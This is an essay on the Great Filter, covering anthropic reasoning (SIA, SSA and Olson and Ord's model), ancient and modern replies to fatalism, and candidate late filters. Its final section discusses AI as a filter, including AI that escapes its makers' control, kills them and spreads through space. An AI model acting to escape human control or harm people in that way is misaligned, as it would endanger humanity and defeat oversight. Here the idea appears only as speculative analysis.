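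*[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* raises and then withdraws the objection that the number of other civilisations shouldn't matter because we already know which planet we are on. We remember the shapes of Earth's continents and the names of its rulers, and no alien in our part of the universe shares those memories. Suppose there are four planets, one of them Earth. If the filter is early, only one of the four develops life, and if it is late, all four do. The chance that Earth is inhabited is then one in four with an early filter and certain with a late one. The other three planets matter only because life on Earth was likely in a world where life is common.

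Another objection is that Grace's model leaves out time. *SIA won't doom you*, by someone who initially accepted the model, points out that we know roughly how old the galaxy is and that every argument about the filter depends on dates. A civilisation that appears early in cosmic history should expect an empty sky even if expansion is common. Any serious version of the argument must therefore include when civilisations appear and how fast they spread.

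Grace thought the conclusion didn't depend on choosing SIA. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, she compared three principles and found that all of them could raise the estimated risk of extinction. The third, full non-indexical conditioning, weights each world by how likely it is to contain anyone with exactly your experiences. It usually agrees with SIA, since such a person is more likely to exist in a larger population.

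SSA was less consistent. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, her summary of the thesis, explains that SSA raises the probability of large filter steps only between stages that the reference class at least partly covers. If the class runs from us to similar people in the future, a large filter between the two would make us a bigger share of the class, so SSA makes such a filter more likely. If the class also extends back to simpler creatures, SSA favours smaller steps between them and us. The three principles agree in many cases, but SSA's support depends on the choice of reference class, which also made the original doomsday argument so fragile.

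### Dividing by *q*

*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord 2021) adds dates and speeds to the argument. In its model, human-stage civilisations appear at random across the universe, and some fraction *q* of them then expand like Hanson's grabby civilisations, all at the same speed *v*. Hanson and his colleagues had treated our date as typical, whereas Olson and Ord use SIA.

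They want to know how SIA changes a person's prior for *q*. The derivation has five steps.

1. Let *γ* be the rate at which human-stage civilisations appear in empty space. Expanding civilisations then appear at the rate *γq*.
2. The share of the universe that they have not yet taken is *e*^(−*γqv*³*s*). Here *s* is a constant that reflects how much space and time there has been for civilisations to appear and reach us.
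3. Observers like us can appear only in empty space, so their number is proportional to *γ* × *e*^(−*γqv*³*s*). SIA weights each combination of *γ*, *q* and *v* by this number.
4. Nobody knows *γ*, even roughly. Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, which means a prior density proportional to 1/*γ*. This cancels the *γ* at the front of the weight and leaves *e*^(−*γqv*³*s*).
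5. Adding up this weight over all values of *γ* gives 1/(*qv*³*s*).

Under SIA, we divide the prior density for *q* by *q* and the density for *v* by *v*³, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If *q* is half as large, human-stage civilisations can be twice as common while leaving just as much empty space, so there are twice as many observers in our position. Our date affects only *s*, which cancels in the rescaling, so the objection about time does not change the result.

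Suppose you start with a uniform prior for *q* between 0.0001 and 1, meaning that intervals of equal length are equally likely. After the division, intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio are equally likely instead, so the interval from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets as much probability as the interval from 0.1 to 1.

| | Uniform prior | After dividing by *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value of *q* | 50% | 11% |
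| Probability that *q* is above 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Probability that *q* is below 1% | 1% | 50% |
| Probability that *q* is below 0.1% | 0.1% | 25% |

The mean comes from dividing the length of the range, almost exactly 1, by the natural logarithm of 10,000, which is about 9.2. The lower end of the range was arbitrary, but it matters a good deal. If the prior runs down to one in 100 million instead, the mean falls to about 5% and the probability that *q* is below 1% rises to 75%. The division mainly magnifies a person's existing suspicion that *q* is tiny. Someone who is sure that *q* lies between 30% and 70% moves her mean only from 50% to 47%.

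The argument also depends on not knowing *γ*. If we knew that human-stage civilisations were extremely rare, we would expect almost all of space to be empty whatever the value of *q*, so finding ourselves in an empty region would not change the prior for *q*. Olson and Ord need a prior for *γ* that runs from below about 0.001 to above about 10,000 appearances per cubic billion light years per billion years. Both limits are well within what scientists currently consider possible.

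Olson and Ord show that harmless explanations of a small *q*, such as a preference for staying at home, can't account for the whole shift. They split *q* into independent chances, such as the chance of surviving until intergalactic travel is possible and the chance of choosing to expand after that. For each chance, SIA divides the prior probability of each possible value by that value. If the survival chance is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, SIA raises the probability of the 10% figure from 50% to 90%, and the expected chance of survival drops from 50% to 18%. This applies only to dangers that every human-stage civilisation faces, and assumes that the chances are unrelated.

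### Can anyone test it?

Olson and Ord think this reasoning can be tested, because it also makes a prediction about spacecraft. Suppose you hear two equally convincing lectures, one arguing that the top practical speed for interstellar expansion is about 10% of the speed of light, and the other that it is about 90%. Dividing by *v*³ makes the slow view about 99.9% likely, because slow expansion leaves room for roughly a thousand times as many civilisations like ours to have appeared by now. Olson and Ord therefore expect unforeseen trouble for projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims to send tiny probes to a nearby star at 20% of the speed of light. If much faster craft come to look practical, something must be wrong with Olson and Ord's use of SIA or with their picture of the universe, and their case for added risk to humanity would lose its support too.

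A disappointing Starshot would be weak evidence for SIA, because engineering projects also fail for lack of money. The prediction about speed depends on how much of the sky astronomers have effectively searched. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, had already calculated that under SIA the chance that at least one expanding civilisation is visible from Earth is 1 − *v*³, with *v* as a fraction of the speed of light. At 20% of the speed of light, that chance is over 99%, so finding none would count heavily against slow expansion.

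Olson and Ord give a formula for the size of this effect. If existing surveys would have detected half of all the expanding civilisations in view, the probability of the slow lecture falls from 99.9% to about 63%. A perfect survey that found nothing would bring it back to 50%. Olson and Ord leave open what share current surveys would have detected, so it is unclear how firm the prediction about speed is.

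A sky survey could weaken the test, but in their model no result, whether empty or full, changes the pessimistic estimate of *q*. That estimate goes away only when humanity begins to expand through the universe. Success is more probable the larger *q* is, so observing it multiplies the density by *q* and exactly undoes the earlier division. They note that this comes too late to guide us.

### The presumptuous philosopher

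The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment invented by Bostrom. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two. The universe contains a trillion trillion observers on the first theory and a trillion times as many on the second. The theories seem equally plausible, and a simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists not to bother running it, since SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times as likely as the first. If they ran the experiment anyway and the result favoured the first theory by a million to one, she would still favour the second by a million to one.

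Most people think her confidence is unjustified, and Grace's argument has the same structure. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found a substantial chance that life begins so rarely that we are alone. SIA removes nearly all of that probability, even without laboratory evidence about how life begins. In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, Finnveden (2019) started with a middle estimate that life begins on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰, far lower than theirs. After applying SIA and the fact that nobody has colonised our galaxy, he found a median of one expanding civilisation per 2.6 × 10¹⁶ planets. He reports broadly the same answer for any prior that gives a reasonable probability to life being that common.

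Even proof that life rarely starts might not show that the filter is behind us. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* considers whether microbes can travel between stars. A universe where they can may contain a billion times as many civilisations as one where they can't, so SIA would strongly favour it. Life that started once could then have spread to billions of planets, and the filter would again probably lie ahead of us. We ought to be suspicious of SIA if it can be reconciled so easily with evidence against a late filter.

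Defenders of SIA answer that SSA has its own presumptuous philosopher problem. If each theory includes at least one observer with your evidence, and the other observers belong to your reference class, SSA favours the smaller universe by a trillion to one, by the same reasoning as the doomsday argument. SSA is therefore no more modest than SIA, but that doesn't make either verdict believable. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* finds the presumptuous philosopher objection to SIA unconvincing, and Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, defends the philosopher at length. But he also says that nobody should be completely certain of any theory of anthropic reasoning, and he dislikes how SIA breaks down when the number of observers may be infinite.

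His point about certainty greatly reduces how much we should update. Suppose you start with the uniform prior from the earlier table, and think there is a 20% chance that SIA is the right rule and an 80% chance that your existence should not change your estimate at all. Averaging the two answers gives a mean for *q* of about 42%, which is below 50% but far above the 11% that SIA gives alone. Grace would reply that the main principles all raise the risk, so we needn't decide between them before becoming more worried. But her comparison leaves out the option of not updating, which people who find the philosopher absurd may well prefer.

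### Are we living in a simulation?

Xu and Shulman accept SIA for the sake of argument but deny that it leads to a late filter. Grace tacitly assumes that people in our position exist only on planets that have not yet expanded into space. But an advanced civilisation might run simulations of its own past, or of other young civilisations, and the simulated people would believe they were at our stage of history. Bostrom's simulation argument holds that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run such simulations, advanced civilisations almost never choose to run them, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

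SIA strongly favours the third possibility, expansion with simulations. In Xu and Shulman's example, an expanding civilisation creates a trillion times as many simulated observers per galaxy as a late filter would leave on ordinary planets. Other things being equal, SIA then makes expansion with simulations a trillion times more likely than a late filter. Doubts about whether simulated people could be conscious hardly weaken this conclusion. Even if you gave the whole scenario only a one in a billion chance, SIA would raise it to odds of about 1,000 to 1.

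The number of simulated observers is greatest when expanding civilisations arise often enough to use most of the universe's resources. A late filter that stopped nearly everyone would leave fewer resources for simulations, so SIA counts against such a filter once simulated observers are included. Xu and Shulman conclude that SIA gives no strong reason to expect a late filter for unsimulated civilisations. They don't recommend SIA, and prefer anthropic decision theory, a rule for choosing actions rather than assigning probabilities.

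Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies SIA, SSA and a decision-theoretic approach to expanding civilisations. It finds that SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations of people like us. The simulation argument is therefore a serious problem for Grace's conclusion if we accept all of SIA's implications. It is hard to see why we should count a huge number of alien observers but not an even larger number of simulated ones.

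The comfort is limited, though. Finnveden already expected in 2019 that most simulations would fake the surrounding space, because that takes far fewer resources than simulating a whole universe, and he noted that whoever runs them can shut them down at any time. Faked space would explain why we see no sign of aliens, but it would also leave the people inside with no galaxies to expand into. He also argued that people outside simulations can have much more influence on the future, so most of the effect of our choices may still come from the case in which we are not simulated.

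If we assume that we are not simulated, Grace's argument still applies. We must then be among the observers on ordinary planets, and there are more of these observers if the filter is late. Xu and Shulman are right that SIA should lead us to think we are simulated, but this does not show that we are safe from a late filter if we are not.

People who reason by SSA have a separate reason for doubt. *Why Doomsday arguments are better than simulation arguments* argues that anyone drawn to doomsday reasoning should resist the conclusion that we are probably simulated. Its arguments against simulation use reference classes that the author considers more robust than Bostrom's, and they don't rely on his assumption that we should spread our belief evenly over all the minds we might be.

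### What if nobody drew us from an urn?

Some critics reject both SSA and SIA because both treat you as the result of a random draw, from actual observers in SSA and possible observers in SIA. They argue that no such draw took place, since you didn't exist before you were given a century and a planet. On this view, your reasoning starts from being this person, here and now, and that fact needs no explanation in terms of chance. The doomsday argument then fails at its first step because your birth rank was never a random number, and the estimate of *q* depends only on ordinary evidence about technology and disasters.

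This objection fits common sense and explains why the doomsday argument feels like a trick. It has less force against Grace than it first appears to, because her conclusion doesn't require anyone to be picked at random. The four-planet example depends only on how likely Earth was to produce people, and an early filter makes that less likely. Olson treats SIA in much the same way, through full non-indexical conditioning. The alternative to our being here is that we don't exist, rather than that someone else gets picked. To reject this version, a critic must also hold that our existence is no evidence about how easily life begins. Carter and Bostrom take that position in the debate over the origin of life, and Whitmire disputes it.

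The version without a draw requires a universe small enough that someone with exactly our memories might never have existed. If the universe is so vast that such a person was bound to exist somewhere, even with a strong early filter, then our existence is equally likely under both hypotheses and doesn't change their odds. As Xu and Shulman remark, the method undermines itself, because it works only if we have no duplicates but overwhelmingly predicts that we have many.

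Treating our existence as only a starting point also causes problems in a very large universe. Suppose one theory implies that almost every astronomer measures the background radiation from the Big Bang at its observed temperature, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Another implies that almost every astronomer measures 10 degrees, while a few get 2.7 because their instruments are faulty. Both theories predict that somebody will measure 2.7. To prefer the first, as physicists would, we have to assume that we are probably not among the few with faulty instruments. That assumption treats us as typical of some group, so a critic who allows it here must explain why she forbids it for birth ranks.

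## If failure is almost certain, is it pointless to try?

Suppose the case for a late filter succeeded, and we knew that almost every human-stage civilisation fails. A fatalist would conclude that humanity may as well stop trying to prevent disaster. Ancient philosophers debated the same kind of inference, using the example of a sick man wondering whether to call a doctor.

### The idle argument

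The Roman statesman Cicero, in *De Fato* (44 BC, translated 1942), sets out what philosophers called the idle argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing at all:

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
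4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero points out that you can make the argument without the word "fate". If "you will recover" has always been true, then you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if it has always been false, you won't. People who despair of the future today rarely believe in fate, but they may well believe that there is already a fact about how things will turn out, which is all this version of the argument requires.

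The best-known reply comes from Chrysippus, a Stoic who believed that everything happens by fate. He granted that some events, such as the death of Socrates, will happen on their appointed day no matter what anyone does, but he argued that others come about only through particular acts. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it makes no sense to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman". Similarly, if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must have an opponent there. Chrysippus called such events "condestinate", meaning fated together. A patient's recovery may be condestinate with his calling the doctor, and in that case the first premise is false.

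The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this reply is exactly right if the idle argument means that what you do has no effect. It leaves open whether fatalism causes other problems for someone deciding what to do. It also says that it is hard to identify exactly which step goes wrong once the word "fate" is removed.

The sceptic Carneades found the idle argument careless and preferred a different one. He argued that if earlier causes bring about everything that happens, then everything happens by necessity and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. The Great Filter has no bearing on this dispute about determinism, because even a 99.9% failure rate among civilisations would not show whether earlier causes had made each failure inevitable.

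### Taking cover from a bomb

Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) describes a version of the argument that was popular in London during the bombing. The siren sounds and you set off for the shelter. A fatalist tells you that either a bomb will kill you tonight or it won't. If it will, your precautions will be ineffective, and if it won't, they are unnecessary, so there is no point in taking them. Londoners applied this reasoning even to single bombs, saying that each one either had your number on it or did not.

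Dummett accepts that if a bomb is going to kill you, any precautions you take will fail. But he objects to calling precautions "superfluous" if you are going to survive, because taking cover may be the reason you survive.

His diagnosis depends on what "if" means. Suppose a woman is going to survive the raid. In one loose sense of "if", she will survive if she doesn't take cover, because she will survive anyway. But in that sense "if she doesn't take cover, she will die" can also be true. Both statements are true as long as she takes cover, because the condition they share is then false. So the fatalist can truly say, in this loose sense, that she will survive if she doesn't take cover, but that gives him no reason to call the shelter useless.

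The half about dying needs similar care, and it matters more for a forecast of doom. Suppose a bomb will kill a man tonight because he will stay in bed instead of taking cover. Any precautions he takes will fail, but only in the empty sense that he takes none. "A bomb will kill me" does not imply "a bomb would kill me even if I took cover". To know the second, he would have to know something about the shelter, such as how thick its roof is. Dummett avoids putting the point in terms of what would happen because he thinks that sense of "if" is notoriously hard to explain, though most people can use it.

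He concedes to the fatalist that if you can predict from causal laws that an event won't occur, you can't consistently believe that you are able to bring it about. But some of our knowledge of the future comes from our own intentions. Someone who has decided to stay at home knows that she won't be on the evening train, but this doesn't mean she was unable to catch it. A forecast that humanity will fail therefore counts against our agency only if it would hold whatever we chose, and not if the forecaster is mostly guessing what we will choose.

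Richard Taylor's *Fatalism* (1962) is a more ambitious attempt to prove that nobody can ever do anything except what they actually do. Suppose a naval commander is choosing between two orders, one that would ensure a battle tomorrow and one that would ensure there is none. If there will be a battle, a necessary condition for giving the second order is missing, because that order could be given only if there were going to be no battle. Taylor assumes that nobody can perform an act when a necessary condition for it is missing, even if that condition lies in the future. The commander therefore can't give the second order. By the same reasoning, he can't give the first if there will be no battle.

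Taylor compares the commander with a man opening a newspaper, who clearly can't affect whether the headline reports a battle from the day before. He thinks the two arguments have the same logical form, so anyone who accepts the one about the newspaper should accept the one about the commander's order.

The standard answer, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that Taylor's assumption is too strong. Performing an act is trivially a necessary condition of performing it, so the assumption implies that people can't perform any act they don't perform. On a more plausible version, you can't perform an act if a necessary condition is missing *and* you have no power to bring it about. The commander has the power to bring about a day without a battle by giving the second order, but the newspaper reader has no such power over yesterday. Taylor himself suggested denying instead that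 statements about tomorrow's battle are already true or false. The novelist David Foster Wallace attacked the argument in his undergraduate thesis, and Sher (2015) thinks anyone defending Taylor now has to meet the standard Wallace set.

### A fatalist argument from the filter

The cosmic version of the idle argument has four steps:

1. Nearly all human-stage civilisations fail.
2. Humanity is a typical human-stage civilisation.
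3. So humanity will almost surely fail.
4. So it is pointless to try to avoid failure.

Bostrom accepts something close to the first three steps on the supposition that the filter is late. The fourth is the fatalist's own addition.

The rest of the argument depends on the first step, which is far from established. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord found that our failure to detect alien civilizations is only very weak evidence for it, and arguments that use our own existence as evidence lead to conflicting conclusions.

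Bostrom relies on the second step when he says we have no reason to think we will be luckier than most other species at our stage. That is a sensible place to start, just as a patient who knows only that her illness kills 95% of those who catch it should begin by putting her own risk at 95%. But the rate for a whole group can be a poor guide to its members. London Review of Books' *Apocalypse not just now*, a review of John Leslie's book *The End of the World*, points out that if a larger share of Floridians are old, Florida could have a higher death rate than Georgia even if everyone would be safer living in Florida. Suppose that each year 0.8 in 1,000 younger Floridians and 40 in 1,000 older ones die, compared with 1 and 50 in Georgia. If 40% of Floridians are old but only 10% of Georgians are, about 16 in 1,000 Floridians die each year, but only 6 in 1,000 Georgians.

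Some kinds of civilisation may also be safer than others, and humanity may belong to a safer kind, but this offers limited comfort. If there have been ten trillion human-stage civilisations and only about one has spread, then any kind with an even chance of spreading can have had only about two members. Whatever made humanity that safe would have to be extremely rare. The same reasoning may count against particular plans for survival, if other civilisations tried them too.

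The third step follows from the first two, but only as a forecast, which averages over everything humanity might do. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity makes a serious effort, and that its chance of success is 50% with that effort and 0.1% without it. The overall chance of success is then about 0.6%, so a forecaster can truthfully say that failure is about 99.4% likely. Yet making the effort would multiply the chance of success by 500.

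The fourth step doesn't follow. A failure rate measures how often people fail given the efforts they make, but not what those efforts achieve. Suppose an illness kills 95% of patients, and a gruelling course of drugs may help. Three hospitals each admit 1,000 equally ill patients, and 950 die at each.

| Hospital | Patients who take the drugs | Survivors among them | Survivors among the others | What the drugs do |
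|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 41 (41%) | 9 of 900 (1%) | Raise the chance of survival by 40 points |
| B | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | There are no others | Unclear, since there is nobody to compare |
| C | 500 | 25 (5%) | 25 of 500 (5%) | Nothing |

Someone who saw only the death rate couldn't tell these hospitals apart. A patient in hospital A who refused the drugs because 95% of patients die would give up her best chance of survival. In hospital B, the drugs may have done nothing, or they may have saved all 50 survivors.

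We are in a worse position than the doctors in hospital B. Most civilisations presumably make some effort to survive, so even a complete list of their fates might not include any that made none. We don't have such a list, and can only infer from the silence an upper limit on how many succeed.

That limit does restrict what common efforts can achieve. The drugs in hospital B can't be saving more than 5% of the people who take them. But the fourth step requires effort to make no difference at all, and the limit still allows a small one. A more cautious pessimist might say only that effort would help too little to be worthwhile. That could be true, but to show it she would have to estimate both how much the effort would help and what it would require, and she can't work out either from a failure rate alone.

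### When the fatalist would be right

Effort is sometimes pointless. The fourth step would hold if humanity's failure were going to happen whatever anyone did, like the death of Socrates in Chrysippus' example.

If physics ruled out expansion between the stars, every attempt would fail, however carefully people planned it. Bostrom thinks we should be extremely reluctant to call a technology forever infeasible unless it conflicts with a hard physical limit. He notes that space travel was science fiction half a century before he wrote, and that the probe Voyager 1 has already left the solar system. But launching a drifting probe is much easier than founding a colony, and nobody has yet shown that colonies around other stars are feasible.

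Trying would also be pointless if an unstoppable process had already begun. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) describes the possibility that a field filling all of space is like a ball trapped in a hollow on a hillside. A powerful enough particle accelerator might dislodge it, creating a tiny bubble in which the field had dropped to the valley below. The bubble would grow at nearly the speed of light, destroy the whole galaxy and keep going. Once it existed, nothing anyone did could save us. But fatalism about the bubble would be wrong until it formed, because people could still decide not to build the accelerator.

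Being powerless over one outcome also doesn't make us powerless over others. A doctor who can't cure a patient can often relieve her pain, and people who could never leave the solar system could still make life better on the planets they have.

The silent sky can't show that we are in either situation, because it would look the same whether every civilisation were helpless or nearly all of them were careless. To defend the fourth step, a fatalist would need evidence about the particular obstacle, such as a result in physics, showing that no available choice could get past it.

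### Staying at home and dying out

"Fail" has so far meant failing to spread visibly through space, which is all a filter strictly implies. As Hanson noted, a civilisation that could never leave its own star might still survive. A filter also doesn't imply that civilisations go badly, although some might. Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe a permanent worldwide totalitarian regime under which humanity could survive indefinitely with most of its potential lost. A civilisation could also spread across a galaxy and be miserable throughout, so getting past the filter would not guarantee a good future.

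Bostrom argues that a single expansionist civilisation could fill the galaxy, and he has other reasons for expecting civilisations to meet with catastrophe rather than stay contentedly at home. Most of the land, minerals and energy that a civilisation could use are in space. Even one that preferred to stay at home might change its mind after fifty thousand years, and a delay that short wouldn't matter. He admits that he can't conclusively rule out civilisations that hide and watch us like animals in a zoo, but finds other explanations more plausible.

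These are good reasons to doubt that every civilisation *chooses* to stay at home, but they don't help us decide whether a civilisation that wanted to leave could. The answer makes a large difference to the forecast. Someone who is certain that the filter is late might think it equally likely that interstellar colonisation is infeasible and that some catastrophe destroys nearly every civilisation. Suppose she gives humanity an 80% chance of a long future around the Sun if colonisation is infeasible, and almost none if catastrophe is the filter. Her estimate of humanity's chance of a long future is then about 40%, even though she thinks its chance of spreading through the galaxy is close to zero.

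Giving up on everything because of the second figure would be a mistake. If colonisation is infeasible, work to prevent nuclear war or epidemics is just as worthwhile as it would be if nobody had thought of a Great Filter.

### What Leslie took from the doomsday argument

Leslie is the best-known defender of the doomsday argument. In his 1996 article, published just before *The End of the World*, he says he was first inclined to put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at only about 5%, based on dangers such as nuclear war, engineered diseases and damage to the ozone layer. The doomsday argument then led him to raise it to 40%. He is somewhat more hopeful in the book, where he puts the chance of avoiding extinction over the same period at perhaps as high as 70%, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later*.

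Leslie did not conclude that effort was pointless. In *The Long View*, a review of Leslie's book, Reilly (1998) reports that Leslie does not think early doom is inevitable and has high hopes that humanity will colonise the galaxy. On Reilly's account, the argument is meant to make people react more vigorously to dangers they might otherwise dismiss as speculative. The critic in the London Review of Books thinks the argument is unsound but agrees about its form. We are supposed to take our best estimate of the risk from ordinary evidence and revise it upwards, without setting a date for doom or a fixed probability.

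The ordinary estimate depends partly on what people do, so effort changes the revised figure too. Leslie's adjustment from 5% to 40% multiplies the odds of extinction by about 13. If better treaties and medicine cut the ordinary estimate to 2.5%, multiplying the new odds by the same factor gives a revised risk of about 25%. These measures therefore lower the risk by 15 percentage points for someone who accepts the adjustment and by 2.5 for someone who rejects it. Effort lowers the risk on either view, though the larger reduction is only as credible as the doomsday argument itself.

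Leslie (1999), in *Risking human extinction*, allows that the argument is weaker if the world is indeterministic, as he thinks it probably is, because the number of people who will ever live may not yet be settled. He adds that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. Leslie (2010), in *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, concludes that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy cannot be high. He still says that we should work to make them as high as possible, and should resist philosophers who argue that human extinction would be no tragedy. In 1996 he had listed such doctrines among the threats to human survival, provided that people listened to philosophers.

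## Which dangers could stop nearly every civilisation?

Many of the dangers that worried Leslie could kill everyone on Earth, but few of them could explain the silent sky. A late filter would have to pass three tests:

1. It catches almost every human-stage civilisation, whatever its biology or politics.
2. It leaves no trace that we could see from space.
3. It is compatible with our having come to exist.

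Most proposed dangers would let too many civilisations survive. In *Don't fear the Filter*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) gives the example of global warming. If it killed 900 million of every billion civilisations, 100 million would still survive. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *Once we can see them, it's too late* that a million alien civilisations might differ from one another more than kangaroos do from squid, and only one would need to spread for us to notice.

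If ten trillion civilisations reached our stage, a danger that stopped 99% of them would still leave 100 billion, but several dangers together could stop nearly all of them. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) proposes that the barrier may be the poor odds of surviving for long in a dangerous universe, rather than any single danger. Seven unrelated dangers that each stopped 99% of civilisations would let through only one in 100 trillion. A constant 1% risk per century would cut the survivors to about one in ten trillion, but only after some 300,000 years. A civilisation with colonies around several stars could survive a disaster on one planet, so its odds depend on how long it takes to get that far. If it takes a thousand years, 90% of civilisations would survive a 1% risk per century. For only one in ten trillion to survive those thousand years, the risk would have to be about 95% per century.

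The other two tests rule out disasters that spread too far. If a disaster spread slowly across a galaxy, we could see it from outside. Leslie's bubble of collapsing space would grow at nearly the speed of light, so nobody would see it before it arrived. But if almost every civilisation set one off, and many civilisations came before us, a bubble would probably have destroyed the Earth long ago. Such a bubble could still kill us if we were the first to make one.

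### Asteroids, war and climate

Bostrom considers asteroids and supervolcanoes poor candidates because some civilisations would be lucky enough to avoid them. Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, and probably less than 1 in 87,000. Even at the higher rate, a civilisation has a 93% chance of lasting a thousand years. Other planets may be more dangerous than Earth, but hardly all of them. *Fermi and Lotka* suggests that gamma-ray bursts may be the closest known thing to a Great Filter. But they also strike at random, and would have to hit nearly every civilisation in the short time between industrialising and colonising space. They are more plausible as an early filter, because they could interrupt evolution at any point over billions of years.

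Nuclear war could destroy a civilisation without leaving much for a distant astronomer to see. But some species may avoid it because they have a single government, little uranium, or a habit of backing down. Bailey notes that humanity has already survived the Cold War, that nuclear states fear retaliation, and that the weapons are hard to build. He also thinks climate change is too slow to be the filter because an intelligent species would have time to respond. This reason is weaker than Alexander's because a species can see a slow danger coming and still fail to act.

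*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* proposes an ecological limit on exponential growth, whether a civilisation is growing on one planet, across a solar system or across a galaxy. If civilisations that reach this limit collapse, it could stop more of them than climate change could, because it doesn't depend on a particular fuel or atmosphere. But a civilisation could survive by growing more slowly, and even slow growth could fill a galaxy in the time available.

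### Dangers that come with knowledge

Bostrom thinks the filter, if it lies ahead, is more likely to be a technological discovery. An engineered pandemic fits this description, and a species it wiped out would leave little to see. But such a pandemic would have to reach every member of nearly every species, including those on remote islands or in sealed habitats. Members of some species may live too far apart for any disease to spread easily, and other species may develop good defences before anyone engineers one.

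A physics accident is a better candidate because the laws of physics are the same everywhere. A comment under *What if post-singularity civilizations expand at the speed of light?* describes a hypothetical experiment that every technological civilisation eventually runs and that wrecks the planet in a way nobody could foresee. If the damage stayed on one planet, the accident would pass all three tests. But nobody has identified such an experiment, and a civilisation would have to run it before settling anywhere else.

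Politics could also create a filter. Hanson's *Two Types of Future Filters* contrasts disasters that a world government might have prevented with those it might cause. Rulers confined to one star might forbid interstellar travel for fear of losing control of distant colonists. Astronomers elsewhere would then see nothing, even though nobody had died. But for this to stop nearly every civilisation, almost all of them would have to impose such a ban and keep it for as long as life survived.

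### Running out of people

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) proposes that civilisations gradually die out because they have too few children. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, and a population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. Dougan projects that the rate will keep falling until it levels off at about 1.35. The population would then peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, fall to about 10 million by 2549 and reach 10,000 around 3000. At 0.6 births per woman, it would reach 10,000 by 2434.

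He expects the same of any alien species that meets four conditions:

- It is at the top of its food chain, so it needs few offspring.
- Its medicine keeps most of its young alive.
- It can control its own reproduction.
- It is comfortable enough for other pursuits to compete with raising young.

A species that dwindled in this way would leave no visible wreckage and do no harm to its neighbours. But the proposal does not easily explain why no group escapes the decline. Suppose a community of 100,000 people keeps growing by 1% a year while everyone else follows Dougan's projection. By 2549 it would have about 18 million members, more than the whole population he projects. Its children might adopt the majority's habits, and Dougan points out that no advanced economy has reversed a falling birth rate. Still, depopulation could be the filter only if every such community failed in nearly every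 species.

Machines might also carry on without their makers. Dougan replies that machines will probably never become conscious, and that they will stop working once nobody is left to need them. His evidence is that we see no machines colonising the galaxy. But he wants depopulation to explain that same absence, which could have many other causes. Machines also might not need to be conscious to build copies of themselves.

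### Could it be AI?

The astronomer Michael Garrett makes the best-known case for AI as the filter in *Is artificial intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He suggests that civilisations develop artificial superintelligence before they have a stable presence on more than one planet, so they have nowhere to recover if it goes wrong. He defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence and can learn faster than people do, in The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*. On his account, a technical civilisation typically lasts less than 200 years, which he finds consistent with the failure of searches for alien signals, even with optimistic values for the other terms in the Drake equation.

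If one new technical civilisation appears in our galaxy each year and lasts 200 years, about 200 exist at any time, scattered among more than 100 billion stars. Radio searches could easily have missed them all. But over ten billion years, ten billion civilisations would have arisen, and if even one had colonised the galaxy, we would expect to see the results. A short average lifetime is therefore enough to explain the lack of radio signals, but AI can explain the lack of colonies only if it stopped practically all ten billion civilisations. Garrett also assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that AI is a natural step in their development, which limits how much an early filter could explain.

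Grace raises a different objection in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. An AI that escaped its makers' control might reshape the reachable universe to suit its own goals. Something from Earth would then have spread through space, so Earth would have passed the whole filter, even though every human was dead. Gregory Lewis makes the same argument in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). If this were the usual fate of civilisations like ours, we should be able to see the AIs they left behind, or those AIs should already have wiped us out.

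The fastest-spreading AIs, like the fastest of Hanson's grabby civilisations, would reach us soon after their light did, so an empty sky doesn't rule them out. But if such AIs were common, some would have started closer or earlier, and we wouldn't be here. So they must be rare in our part of the universe, and something other than AI has to explain why.

Garrett's idea could still be right if AI destroys its makers and then stops working, perhaps because it helps them fight a war that ruins its own power supply. Such an AI would leave little to detect and pose no threat to other planets. But this would have to happen to most AIs, even though very different species would build them for very different purposes. Alexander accepts that hostile AI might meet the requirements in theory, but finds it hard to believe that it would destroy almost every civilisation.

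*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, a post from 2026, reasons that if AI were the filter, we would see its artefacts. That is a good argument against AI as the explanation for the empty sky, but a poor reason to worry less about AI. If 90% of civilisations in one universe lost control to an AI that then expanded, and 90% in another kept control and expanded themselves, something would spread from nearly every inhabited planet in both. An empty sky would be equally surprising in each, so we couldn't use it to work out which universe we live in. And if we are alone because life hardly ever begins, the sky would look just as empty whether or not our own AI was about to kill us.

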